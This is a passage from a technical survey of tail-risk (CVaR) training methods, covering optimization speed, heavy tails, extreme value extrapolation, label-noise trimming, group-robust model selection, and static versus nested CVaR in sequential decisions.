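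The ranking was different in practice. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using a digit dataset and the 1,000-class ImageNet. Training with minibatches of 50 to 5,000 examples took 9 to 16 times less computation than the full-data method on the digits, and 27 to 36 times less on ImageNet. The multilevel estimator was much slower than minibatches because its occasional large corrections made the gradient noisy. In a timed comparison on a chi-square objective, it didn't get within 2% of the best training loss on either dataset.

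The models themselves improved moderately. On the digits, DRO lowered the worst subgroup's log loss by 17.5% to 27% but barely improved its accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

### Sampling the hard examples more often

A learner can also avoid wasting computation by drawing hard examples more often. Curi and colleagues frame training as a game between a model that lowers the loss and a sampler that favors examples with high losses. The sampler starts with equal probabilities. In each round it draws an example, the model takes an ordinary gradient step on it, and the sampler raises that example's weight according to its loss. An example's probability of being drawn is proportional to its chance of belonging to a random subset of αn examples, so no probability exceeds CVaR's cap of 1/(αn).

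Because the sampling already draws hard examples more often, gradients don't need to be multiplied by 1/α. In one comparison on deep networks, this method reached 85% training accuracy after 7 passes through the data, while average-loss training took 9 passes and a smoothed version of the threshold formula took 21. The original formula never got above 70%.

The guarantee is weaker than these results. The number of steps needed grows roughly as n/δ², as for the full-data method, because the sampler gets information on only one example (or batch) at a time. The proof also assumes that training can nearly solve a weighted problem at every step, which nobody can ensure for a deep network.

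The threshold formula's low accuracy comes partly from the CVaR objective itself, not only from poor optimization. On the binary classification datasets, the formula reached a lower CVaR than adaptive sampling, but its predictions were close to uniform. The same thing happens in the earlier case of two labels, where a small enough α moves both predictions to 0.5. Adaptive sampling may have produced more useful classifiers partly because it didn't fully minimize CVaR.

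Focusing too early on hard examples is also risky. If the sampler stops drawing an example, it will miss it when a change in the model makes that example hard. Asness and colleagues call this locking in to a wrong tail set. Their algorithm gradually concentrates on the tail while keeping every example's probability strictly between zero and the cap. They proved that it converges for convex losses and tested it on portfolios, support vector machines and the design of physical structures.

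### When heavy tails make the decision unstable

The error of B/√(αn) assumes that losses have a maximum. In February 2026, Mulumudi and colleagues gave bounds for heavy-tailed losses, which have no maximum and are occasionally enormous. They assume only that the average of loss^(1+λ) is finite, for some λ between 0 and 1. The CVaR of the trained model then exceeds the best possible by at most an amount proportional to

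(1/α) · (d/n)^(λ/(1+λ)),

where d measures the complexity of the set of models, and a logarithmic factor is left out. They also proved that no method can do substantially better without stronger assumptions.

The bound depends more strongly on α than the one for bounded losses does. Keeping the same guaranteed error when α drops from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 10 times as many examples with bounded losses, 100 times as many with λ = 1 (which allows any losses with finite variance), and 1,000 times as many with λ = 0.5. A smaller α leaves fewer examples in the tail, and with heavy tails the losses that remain are also more spread out.

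Errors in the estimate can change which model training selects. Suppose the ten worst losses average 5 for one model and 6 for another. If a new example has a loss of 50 under the first model, it displaces a loss of about 5 and raises that model's average to about 9.5, so a single observation can reverse the ranking.

Mulumudi and colleagues proved that more data may remove this problem only slowly. In their construction, one of two models has the lower true CVaR, and the losses have a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2, but no higher finite moment. The probability of drawing a sample in which a single observation can change which model is chosen falls no faster than n^(1−p), apart from a logarithmic factor. With p = 1.5, a hundred times more data lowers this bound by a factor of only about ten. The construction is a worst case and changes with n, so it doesn't show how often real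 models are unstable.

The threshold can be unstable too. The ten-loss example has no losses between 0.5 and 1.9, so a tiny shift of probability toward the large losses moves the VaR from 0.5 to 1.9. CVaR hardly changes, but the set of examples counted as the tail may change. Mulumudi and colleagues show that the threshold is stable only if enough losses lie close to it.

One remedy is to limit the influence of extreme losses. Mulumudi and colleagues cap large losses, split the data into blocks, and take the median of the blocks' estimates. This also protects against a small share of corrupted examples, such as mislabeled ones, but it is computationally feasible only for problems with few parameters. A more basic drawback for safety is that a cap reduces the influence of a real disaster as much as that of a data error.

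### Extrapolating to rarer losses

Extreme value theory uses moderately rare events to estimate the size of rarer ones. It rests on a theorem about excesses, the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold u. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0.

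The scale σ determines the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger ones become rare. The tail follows a power law when ξ is positive, is exponential when ξ = 0, and ends at a maximum loss when ξ is negative.

Once σ and ξ have been fitted to the losses above u, CVaR further out follows from a formula. Let s be the probability of exceeding u, divided by α. If s is above 1 and ξ is below 1, then

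CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], or u + σ · (1 + ln s) when ξ = 0.

Suppose that u = 10, 5% of losses exceed it, σ = 2 and ξ = 0. For α = 0.001, s is 0.05/0.001 = 50, and

CVaR = 10 + 2 · (1 + ln 50) = 10 + 2 · 4.91 ≈ 19.8.

The VaR here is 10 + 2 · ln 50 ≈ 17.8. In an exponential tail, losses above any threshold exceed it by σ on average, so with σ = 2 the CVaR is about 19.8. With 1,000 examples, a direct estimate of this CVaR would use only the largest loss, whereas the fit uses about 50 losses.

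CVaR depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. With the other numbers unchanged, it is 27.3 at ξ = 0.2 and 44.8 at ξ = 0.4. When the true shape is 0, a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from 50 excesses has a standard error of about 0.14, so 50 excesses often aren't enough to distinguish a CVaR of 19.8 (ξ = 0) from one of 27.3. Lowering the threshold u provides more excesses but may make the approximation worse.

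Deo proved that for light tails, the ratio of the extrapolated risk to the true risk approaches 1 as the sample grows and the tail fraction shrinks, even when the fraction is so small that the sample contains hardly any losses that extreme. For heavy tails, only the ratio of the logarithms of the two risks approaches 1, so the estimate can still be wrong by a large factor.

### Training policies on an extrapolated tail

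*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, October 2026) uses this formula as a training objective for neural networks. An earlier method estimated the gradient by changing one parameter at a time, which is impractical for a large network. The new method holds u fixed at each step and differentiates the formula through the sampled losses, so a single calculation gives the gradient for every parameter. If no threshold passes a goodness-of-fit test, training uses the ordinary CVaR estimate instead.

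Pérez Mendoza and Godin's main test was hedging a call option. The seller of the option must pay the amount by which a stock's price exceeds 140 after 63 trading days. The simulated stock starts at 100 and jumps about once every ten years, usually upward. Each day, a network sets how much of the stock to hold to offset the possible payment. They trained two networks to minimize CVaR at α = 0.001, one using the ordinary estimate and the other using the extrapolated estimate, and kept everything else the same.

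They tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payoffs. The table gives the hedging error, where positive numbers are losses:

| Hedging error | Ordinary paths, direct CVaR | Ordinary paths, extrapolated | Extreme paths, direct CVaR | Extreme paths, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
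| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

Extrapolation reduced the mean loss on the extreme paths by 43%, with no apparent increase on ordinary paths. The advantage persisted with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths, although more paths didn't clearly improve either method.

The result doesn't show that extrapolation lowered the CVaR that both networks trained on. Across four training runs per method, validation CVaR at α = 0.001 fell faster with extrapolation over roughly the first 15 passes, but was similar for both methods after about 20. The extreme test selects paths by the option's payoff, and the largest payoffs don't always cause the largest hedging errors, so a network can do better on those paths without lowering its overall tail risk.

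*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distribution to a safety constraint. Its agents maximize reward while keeping a high quantile of an episode's total cost, estimated from the fitted distribution, below a limit. In simulated navigation and movement tasks, average cost stayed below the limit once training had found a safe policy, and in one task the fit needed only 10 samples. But with so few samples, single extreme values distorted the fit unless the method also reused reweighted data from earlier policies. The method also sets the threshold at the mean cost, although the theorem applies to high thresholds. The training curves show average costs, not how often individual episodes exceeded the limit.

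### What the fit cannot extrapolate

The fit assumes that the losses beyond the data continue the pattern of the losses just above u. A goodness-of-fit test can check this only where there are data, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin note that passing it doesn't prove the tail has the assumed form. Their training and test paths also come from the same simulator, so the extreme paths contain larger or less favorable jumps but no new kind of event.

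The fitted curve can badly underestimate CVaR when a rare failure has a different cause from the recorded losses. Suppose the example with a CVaR of 19.8 describes a delivery robot whose recorded losses come from delays and scratched parcels. The robot also has an undiscovered software fault that causes a loss of 10,000 in one delivery out of 100,000. At α = 0.001, the fault makes up 1% of the tail and adds about 100 to CVaR, so the true value is about 120. But a sample of 1,000 deliveries misses the fault 99% of the time, and the fitted curve then still gives 19.8 because the excesses from delays and scratches contain no information about the software.

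Training on the extrapolated value can't correct the fault either. The support limit still applies, because the gradient comes only from the sampled deliveries.

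## Setting the tail level when groups are unknown and labels are wrong

Many services don't know which groups their users belong to, and CVaR can be used without that information. Training on the worst 5% of examples minimizes an upper bound on the average loss of every subpopulation that makes up at least 5% of the data. But the worst 5% also includes examples that are mislabeled, ambiguous or impossible for any model to get right, and these can take a larger share of the training weight as the tail fraction α gets smaller.

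### Early results without group labels

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies a service that retrains on data from the users it keeps. Users are more likely to leave if the model works badly for them. Their group then supplies less data for the next round, and the next model works even worse for the members who remain.

A small imbalance is enough to start this. Suppose two equally large groups need predictions of −1 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the model makes the same prediction for everyone. Average-loss training predicts 0, so both groups have a loss of 1. Suppose also that in each round, a share e^(−loss) of each group's users stays and the same number of newcomers joins each group. If one group is 1% above its equilibrium size and the other 1% below, the prediction moves by 0.01 toward the larger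 group. A larger share of that group then stays, and a smaller share of the other, so after one round both are about 1.1% away from equilibrium. The imbalance keeps growing in later rounds.

As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues minimized the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball in every round. In a simulated classification problem, average-loss training began to fail the minority after about 300 rounds in most runs, while DRO kept accuracy for the minority at about 80%.

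They also tested the method on text autocomplete, training simple language models on various mixes of African-American and Standard American English from 366,361 tweets. Each of 1,000 crowd workers copied ten tweets with the help of one model, and the workers' answers were then used to simulate how the user base would change. DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale for African-American English, the minority dialect. The share of its users who would stay rose from 0.7 to 0.85, while both measures fell slightly for the majority. The workers were copying other people's tweets and only stated whether they would keep using the system, so this is weaker evidence than departures from a real service.

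Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested chi-square balls on several kinds of hidden minority. In one experiment, they replaced up to 10% of MNIST's handwritten training digits with typewritten ones, then trained a linear classifier on features from a neural network. The table gives the error rate on typewritten digits, in percent:

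| Typewritten share of training data | All digits, average-loss training | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, average-loss training | Digit 9, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.4 | 16.8 | 30.1 | 26.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.1 | 10.4 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| 1% | 6.0 | 5.2 | 10.7 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

DRO lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 points. When the training data had no typewritten digits, it reduced the error on typewritten 9s but raised the error on typewritten 6s from 35.6% to 38.4%. That fits the support limit, since reweighting handwritten digits can help with typewritten ones only by luck.

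In another experiment, Duchi and Namkoong predicted communities' violent crime rates from 122 attributes. DRO's median error was similar to that of standard regularized regression or slightly higher, but its largest error was much smaller. They also classified photographs of 120 dog breeds, counting a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five. DRO raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% to 17% and overall accuracy from 28% to 38%. Overall accuracy would not have risen if DRO had only traded average performance for tail performance, and Duchi and Namkoong suspect that it was partly acting as a regularizer.

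### What fills the tail

Typewritten digits with correct labels are a favorable case. When some labels are wrong, the mislabeled examples move further into the tail as the model improves. If a model gives the true label a probability of 0.95, a wrong label on that example has a log loss of at least 3.0. If the probability rises to 0.99, the loss rises to at least 4.6.

Suppose 2% of 100,000 training examples have wrong labels and α is 0.05. The tail holds 5,000 examples. If all 2,000 mislabeled examples are in it, they take 40% of the weight, compared with 2% in average-loss training. A correctly labeled minority group that makes up 1% of the data could take at most 20%. At α = 0.2, the mislabeled examples' share would be 10%, and at α = 0.02 they could fill the entire tail.

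Ambiguous examples have high losses even under a perfect model. In the earlier case of two labels with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a model that predicts exactly those probabilities has a loss of 1.61 whenever the rarer label occurs. A minority example whose correct label gets a probability of 0.3 has a loss of only 1.20, although better training might lower it. CVaR ranks examples by their loss, regardless of how much training could reduce it.

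Duchi and Namkoong proved a theorem about a model that predicts a single point for data from several groups, each scattered around its own center with the same normal noise. As α shrinks to zero, the CVaR solution approaches the point that minimizes the greatest distance to any center, however small the groups are. With centers at 0 and 1, that point is 0.5, a fair compromise. But if one record in a thousand has a misplaced decimal point and these records cluster around 100, they count as a group too, and the solution approaches 50.

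### Dropping the highest losses first

In their 2021 paper on DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), Zhai and colleagues first tested CVaR and chi-square DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. On its 5,049 training examples, these methods did worse than average-loss training, both on average and on the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Test accuracy fluctuated during training even though the DRO losses fell steadily, so poor optimization wasn't the cause.

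They then trained a model on the average loss, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this with a new model until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both DRO methods became stable and, by Zhai's later account, did better than average-loss training. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, the instability returned, but average-loss training was hardly affected.

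The flipping test is more convincing than the removal test because it adds known errors. The removal test dropped a fifth of the data without establishing that any of it was wrong. Average-loss training predicts only about 69% of COMPAS test cases correctly, so many of the 1,000 removed examples were probably accurate records of people who did something unexpected.

DORO builds the removal into each training step:

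1. Compute the losses in a batch and sort them.
2. Drop the share ε with the highest losses.
3. Compute CVaR, or the chi-square worst case, on the remaining examples, and update the model to reduce it.

In the ten-loss example, setting ε = 0.1 removes the largest loss, 4.0. With α = 0.2, the tail then holds 0.2 · 9 = 1.8 of the remaining nine examples, and the objective is (1.9 + 0.8 · 0.5)/1.8 = 1.28, compared with 2.95 when all ten losses are kept.

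The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in parentheses. On CelebA and CivilComments, Zhai and colleagues used 16 overlapping groups.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 68.8 (69.3) | 53.9 (95.0) | 64.6 (92.0) |
| CVaR | 68.2 (68.5) | 66.4 (82.8) | 63.9 (89.1) |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 (69.4) | 72.2 (92.9) | 68.0 (90.5) |
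| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 (67.9) | 67.8 (83.9) | 65.6 (90.1) |
| Chi-square DORO | 69.2 (69.6) | 68.3 (82.2) | 67.2 (90.1) |

On CelebA, plain CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered average accuracy by 12.2 points. Trimming raised worst-group accuracy by a further 5.8 points and recovered most of the lost average accuracy. The gains on COMPAS are tiny, and on CivilComments the confidence intervals overlap.

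The CVaR result used α = 0.1, while CVaR-DORO used α = 0.2 and ε = 0.005, which drops two examples from each batch of 400. At α = 0.2 without trimming, worst-group accuracy was 49.9%, so dropping those two examples raised it by 22 points. But DORO has an extra setting to tune, and the baseline may be weak. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% on CelebA from well-tuned average-loss training, with a larger network and the usual four groups.

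On CelebA, with ε at 0.01, worst-group accuracy peaked at α = 0.25 and fell again at 0.3. The peak is about 30 times the α recommended in theory, which is the share of the smallest group, blond men, at about 0.008. The bound on the group's loss doesn't hold at α = 0.25, but label noise is a plausible reason why it works better anyway. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of CelebA's labels are wrong, because ε = 0.005 worked best. Without trimming, errors at that rate could receive over 60% of the weight at α = 0.008, but only 2% at α = 0.25.

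### Why trimming also removes real failures

A rare failure and a wrong label can look identical in the data. Zhai and colleagues' proof that no method can do much better than DORO in the worst case relies on this. For example, suppose model A has no loss on 99% of examples and a loss of 100 on the other 1%, while model B has a loss of 10 on every example. At α = 0.05, A has a CVaR of 20 and B has a CVaR of 10, so B is better if the 1% are real cases. If they are errors, A's true CVaR is 0 and A is better. The observed losses are the same in both situations, so any rule that uses only the data will, in one of them, choose the model whose true CVaR is higher by 10.

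Trimming always relies on the assumption that the highest losses are errors. On CelebA, average-loss training misclassifies a little under half of the worst group. If that group is blond men, the misclassified ones make up about 0.4% of all photographs, less than the 0.5% that DORO drops. The group's accuracy rose with DORO, so other examples presumably had even higher losses. But the worse a failure is, the more likely DORO is to drop it. If a failure occurred once in 10,000 examples and had the highest loss of all, DORO would drop it every time it appeared.

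DORO's guarantee for groups doesn't resolve this. It says that the worst group's loss is at most the larger of three times the trimmed objective and

(3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² bounds the mean squared loss and α is the smallest group's share. For ε = 0.005 and α = 0.008, this expression is about 27σ. A group of that size can't have a mean loss above σ/√α, or about 11σ, under any model, so the guarantee is empty for CelebA's smallest group.

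Trimming may not even remove the errors, because errors that resemble one another can pull the model toward them and end up with low losses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives a counterexample for estimating a mean in many dimensions. Suppose there are 100 dimensions, the clean points are centered on zero with a variance of 1 in each dimension, and 10% of the data are false points at 10 on one axis and zero on the others. The overall mean is then at about 1 on that axis. The loss is the squared distance from this mean, which is about 101 for a typical clean point but only 81 for the false points. Trimming the highest losses therefore drops clean points, and the next estimate moves closer to the false ones.

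Trimming by loss is still common. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, filter out poorly fitting observations during training. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) develops robustness theory for a version of CVaR that leaves out the extreme end of the tail. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) extends trimming and reweighting to patient survival models, where one patient's loss can depend on the others. All three methods treat poorly fitting examples as bad data, so they can also discard valid examples on which the model fails.

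### Fixing the set of hard examples in advance

CVaR training selects a new tail in every batch, while *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) selects the hard examples once. It trains a first model on the average loss, stops early, and collects the training examples that the model misclassifies. It then trains a second model on data that repeat those examples many times. The method assumes that a model learns the shortcut early in training, so its mistakes at that stage are mostly examples where the shortcut fails. If the first model trains too long, it fits every training example and there are no mistakes left to collect, a weakness that *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also points out.

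On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, this method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over average-loss training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the worst-group accuracy gap between average-loss training and group DRO, and did much better than CVaR. One likely reason is that the set stays fixed, so mislabeled examples can't make up more and more of the tail as the model learns the rest.

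But wrong labels can get into the fixed set. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added poisoned examples to Waterbirds, amounting to 1% of the training set. These were majority-group images with a trigger pattern and a wrong label, meant to teach the model to misclassify any image with the trigger. Just Train Twice selected 94.6% of the waterbirds on land, a minority group (about 53 images), and 98.5% of the poisoned images (about 47), along with about 230 ordinary majority images. In one experiment, repeating the poisoned examples raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

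Defenses against poisoning have the opposite problem. One that removes outliers during training also removed minority examples, and worst-group accuracy was 41% instead of 55%. Combining the two kinds of method didn't help, because a defense strict enough to stop the attack removed too much of the minority, and a milder one left enough poison for the second model to learn. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no rule based on loss can separate poisoned examples from minority ones. The errors they studied came from an attacker, though, and accidental errors may be easier to find.

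### Using more than the loss

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that random label errors are less likely than minority examples to stay in the tail, because their losses vary erratically during training while those of minority examples stay high. When 10% or 20% of the labels in an image dataset were corrupted, giving more weight to high-loss examples worked better than giving more weight to random ones. The tests concerned unfamiliar inputs rather than minority groups, so the result supports the argument only indirectly.

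Clean reference data make it easier to tell minority examples from mislabeled ones. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training example affects the loss on a small set with correct labels and known groups. Correctly labeled minority examples mostly got more weight than majority ones, and almost all mislabeled minority examples got a weight near zero. Worst-group accuracy barely fell when the researchers added label noise. This is the best answer to the dilemma so far, but it requires someone to have already identified the groups and checked a sample of each.

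Group labels alone don't make training robust to wrong class labels. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 90.6% to 52.2% when 30% of the labels are wrong. AFR, which gives more weight to examples that a first model handles badly, falls from 88.3% to 52.9%. If the groups are defined using the noisy labels, about 1,050 of the 3,500 landbirds on land would join the 39 correctly labeled waterbirds on land, so 96% of that minority group would be mislabeled, which would explain group DRO's drop. The paper's proposed method matches examples to a reference for each class instead of selecting them by loss, and it is more robust to the noise.

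Recorded attributes can also limit which examples may form a group. In *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) learn hidden groups from attributes such as sex, race and income, and train on a mix of the average loss and the worst group's loss. In one version, group membership depends only on those attributes, so examples with randomly mistyped outcomes can't form a group of their own. But this version can't protect a minority that the attributes don't distinguish.

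### Choosing a model without group labels

The CelebA results for DORO still depended on group labels, because Zhai and colleagues used a group-labeled validation set to choose which pass's model to keep, though they didn't use the labels to update the model. That choice matters a great deal when training is unstable. In one comparison, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across passes was 21.5 points for CVaR and 16.8 for CVaR-DORO, against 8.6 for average-loss training.

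They then tried selection rules that need no group labels. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on CelebA, in percent, with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.005 where they apply:

| Training method | Chosen with group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest CVaR-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 38.8 |
| CVaR-DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
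| Chi-square DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Chi-square DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 23.6 |

Without group labels, DORO loses its advantage, and no method does better than average-loss training. The CVaR-DORO model that did best on the worst group had an average accuracy of 92.9%, but models from other training passes reached 95.6%, so selecting by average accuracy rejects the model the user wants. Selecting by CVaR fails because CVaR is only an upper bound on the worst group's loss, and the model with the lowest bound needn't have the lowest worst-group loss.

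A better rule would need some assumption about the groups. Zhai and colleagues point out that, by Hu and colleagues' theorem, any rule that ignores groups does no better for some set of groups than selecting for the highest average accuracy. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues found group-labeled validation data essential for tuning Just Train Twice.

Duchi and Namkoong suggest two ways to supply such an assumption. One is to sort the data by outcome, split them into five equal groups, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other is to tune on a small sample from a population known to be harder than average. In a simulation with a continuous range of groups, they tuned on 100 examples from a moderately unusual group, and the model did well on a much rarer group that never appeared in training. Both methods worked in simulations, where the hard cases resembled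 the proxy. But on CelebA, sorting by hair color alone would not reveal a problem with blond men.

Labeling a few groups by hand may take less work than it seems. Finding 50 blond men in CelebA would mean checking about 5,900 randomly chosen photographs, but only about 900 if they all came from those labeled "blond". An accuracy of 70% measured on 50 examples has a standard error of 6.5 points, which is too imprecise to rank similar models but enough to distinguish 72% from 45%.

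### Inspecting the tail before training on it

A developer can check what the tail contains before giving it more weight. The losses should come from models that didn't train on the examples being scored, for instance through cross-validation, because a network that has memorized a wrong label has almost no loss on it. Reviewers can then label a random sample of the tail without seeing the recorded labels, and sort the examples into label errors, ambiguous cases and real model failures. If 40% of a sample of 200 are label errors, that estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

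Repeating the training with different random seeds may help to prioritize examples for review, since those with consistently high losses are better candidates for a real minority. The review is still necessary because systematic errors, such as the mislabeled species in Waterbirds, could produce losses as consistent as a minority's.

The review also shows whether any α can work. Let p be the share of the smallest group to protect, η the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, and s the largest share of the weight that errors may take. Covering the group requires α ≤ p. Keeping the errors within their limit, even if all of them are in the tail, requires α ≥ η/s. Both are possible only if

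η ≤ s · p.

If wrong labels may make up at most 10% of the tail, protecting a group that is 1% of the data requires that no more than one label in 1,000 be wrong. If 2% of labels are wrong, α must be at least 0.2, which protects only groups that make up a fifth or more of the data.

Correcting labels is then more useful than adjusting α. In the case with 100,000 examples, reviewing the worst 5% means checking 5,000, and could find most of the 2,000 errors. Unlike trimming, reviewing keeps the real failures in the training data. A developer who still wants to trim afterwards can exempt the failures that reviewers have confirmed.

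## Defining tail risk over a sequence of decisions

For a sequence of decisions, a designer can apply CVaR once to the whole episode (static CVaR) or again at every step (nested CVaR). With c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on for the losses at each step, the two objectives are:

- Static: CVaR(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)
- Nested: CVaR(c₁ + CVaR(c₂ + CVaR(c₃ + …)))

The nested calculation works backwards from the last step, replacing the uncertain future loss in each state with its CVaR. At α = 1, both objectives equal the expected total loss. At smaller α, they can rank two policies in opposite orders.

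### Two unlikely events in a row

Suppose an agent loses 100 if two independent events, each with a probability of 10%, happen one after the other, and otherwise loses nothing. The probability of the loss is 1%. At α = 0.1, the tail is the worst 10% of outcomes, and the loss makes up a tenth of it, so static CVaR is 10.

Nested CVaR is calculated backward, starting from the state after the first event. In that state, the chance of losing 100 is 10%, which fills the whole tail, so the CVaR is 100. At the start, the agent has a 10% chance of reaching this state, which again fills the tail, so the nested CVaR is also 100, the same as if the loss were certain.

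The dual form of CVaR explains the gap. Under static CVaR, the worst-case distribution can make a whole episode at most 1/α times as likely, which raises its probability from 1% to 10% in this example. Nested CVaR applies that limit to each step separately, so a sequence of H steps can become up to (1/α)^H times as likely.

The effect grows quickly with the length of the episode. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, consider an agent with a 5% chance of dying at each step. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR treats this as a 50% chance. Over ten steps, the true chance of survival is about 60%, but nested CVaR puts it at 0.1%. In another example, each stage gains 1 with 90% probability and loses 1 with 10% probability. Over ten independent stages, the worst tenth of episodes still end with an average gain of about 4.3. Nested CVaR gives a loss of 10, which happens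 only if all ten stages go badly, and the probability of that is one in ten billion.

Nested CVaR also depends on when information arrives. If a single event with a probability of 1% determined whether the loss of 100 occurred, nested CVaR would be 10 instead of 100. Dividing an episode into shorter steps may therefore change the objective without changing any possible outcome.

Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a sure loss of 50 or to a 25% chance of losing 100. At α = 0.5, both branches have a CVaR of 50, so nested CVaR is 50. Static CVaR is 62.5 because it averages the worst half of all episodes, which includes every loss of 100.

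### A plan the agent later rejects

Now suppose that an agent reaches a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. In the bad state, it can accept a sure loss of 50 or take a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 100. The table gives the CVaR of each choice at α = 0.1:

| How the agent applies CVaR | Sure loss | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, to the whole episode (static) | 50 | 40 | Gamble |
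| In the bad state, to what remains | 50 | 100 | Sure loss |
| At every step, working backwards (nested) | 50 | 100 | Sure loss |

Calculated from the start, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those that reach the bad state, where the gamble loses 40 on average. If the agent recalculates at α = 0.1 once it is in the bad state, the new calculation covers only the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes, in which the gamble always loses 100. The agent therefore abandons its original plan, a reversal called time inconsistency.

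One way to avoid it is precommitment, in which the agent keeps judging its choices from the start of the episode and adjusts α along the way to do so. The whole bad state belongs to the original tail, so the agent uses α = 1 there and compares average losses. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) describes the same change in α, from 0.1 to 1, in a similar problem where the nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5.

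The case for precommitment rests on results over many episodes. In 1,000 episodes, about 100 reach the bad state. Taking the sure loss every time loses 5,000 in total, while gambling loses about 4,000. An operator who cares about the worst tenth of all episodes should therefore prefer the gamble. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) adds that static CVaR matches how people usually understand risk, while nested policies are harder to interpret and often too conservative.

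Supporters of time consistency judge the choice from within the bad state. If that state is a surgical complication, a 40% chance of disaster is no more acceptable to the patient who has it because the 900 others avoided it. Precommitment also makes the agent risk-neutral just when things have gone wrong.

After good luck, a precommitted agent can become more cautious. Gagne and Dayan simulated agents crossing a grid with a lava pit along the bottom. The precommitted agent took a fairly risky route at first and, having survived, kept farther from the pit later. The nested agent went straight to the top row before crossing.

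Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, state the consistency requirement formally. If two plans have the same loss now, and one is at least as good as the other in every situation that may follow, it must be at least as good now. Under a few basic conditions, only measures with the nested form meet this requirement. Ruszczyński (2009), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, had already derived the equations for finding the best policy under such measures.

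Consistency alone doesn't settle the choice, though, because whether a plan is consistent depends on the risk measure the agent uses later. The precommitted plan is inconsistent if the agent must use α = 0.1 in every state, but consistent if α adjusts. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (November 2026), Shapiro and Li proved more generally that, for any policy that no other policy beats in every outcome, one can construct later risk measures that make it consistent. Those measures may not reflect what anyone cares about.

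### Why the usual recursion fails

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman recursion, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. This works for expected loss because the mean over all episodes is a weighted average of the means in each branch.

Static CVaR has no such rule. At α = 0.1, the gamble and a sure loss of 100 both have a CVaR of 100 in the bad state, but from the start the gamble has a CVaR of 40 and the sure loss 100. A recursion that stores only the 100 for the bad state would give both the same value at the start. Shapiro and Li recount that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, only the expected value and the worst case can be built up from one-step measures of the same kind. These are the two extremes of CVaR.

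The best action can also depend on what has already happened. Suppose that an agent first loses 50 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, and then reaches the same state either way. There it must choose between a sure loss of 20 and a 10% chance of losing 100. At α = 0.1, the static CVaR of the total loss is:

| Policy | Static CVaR |
|---|---|
| Always take the sure loss | 70 |
| Always gamble | 105 |
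| Take the sure loss after losing nothing, gamble after losing 50 | 60 |

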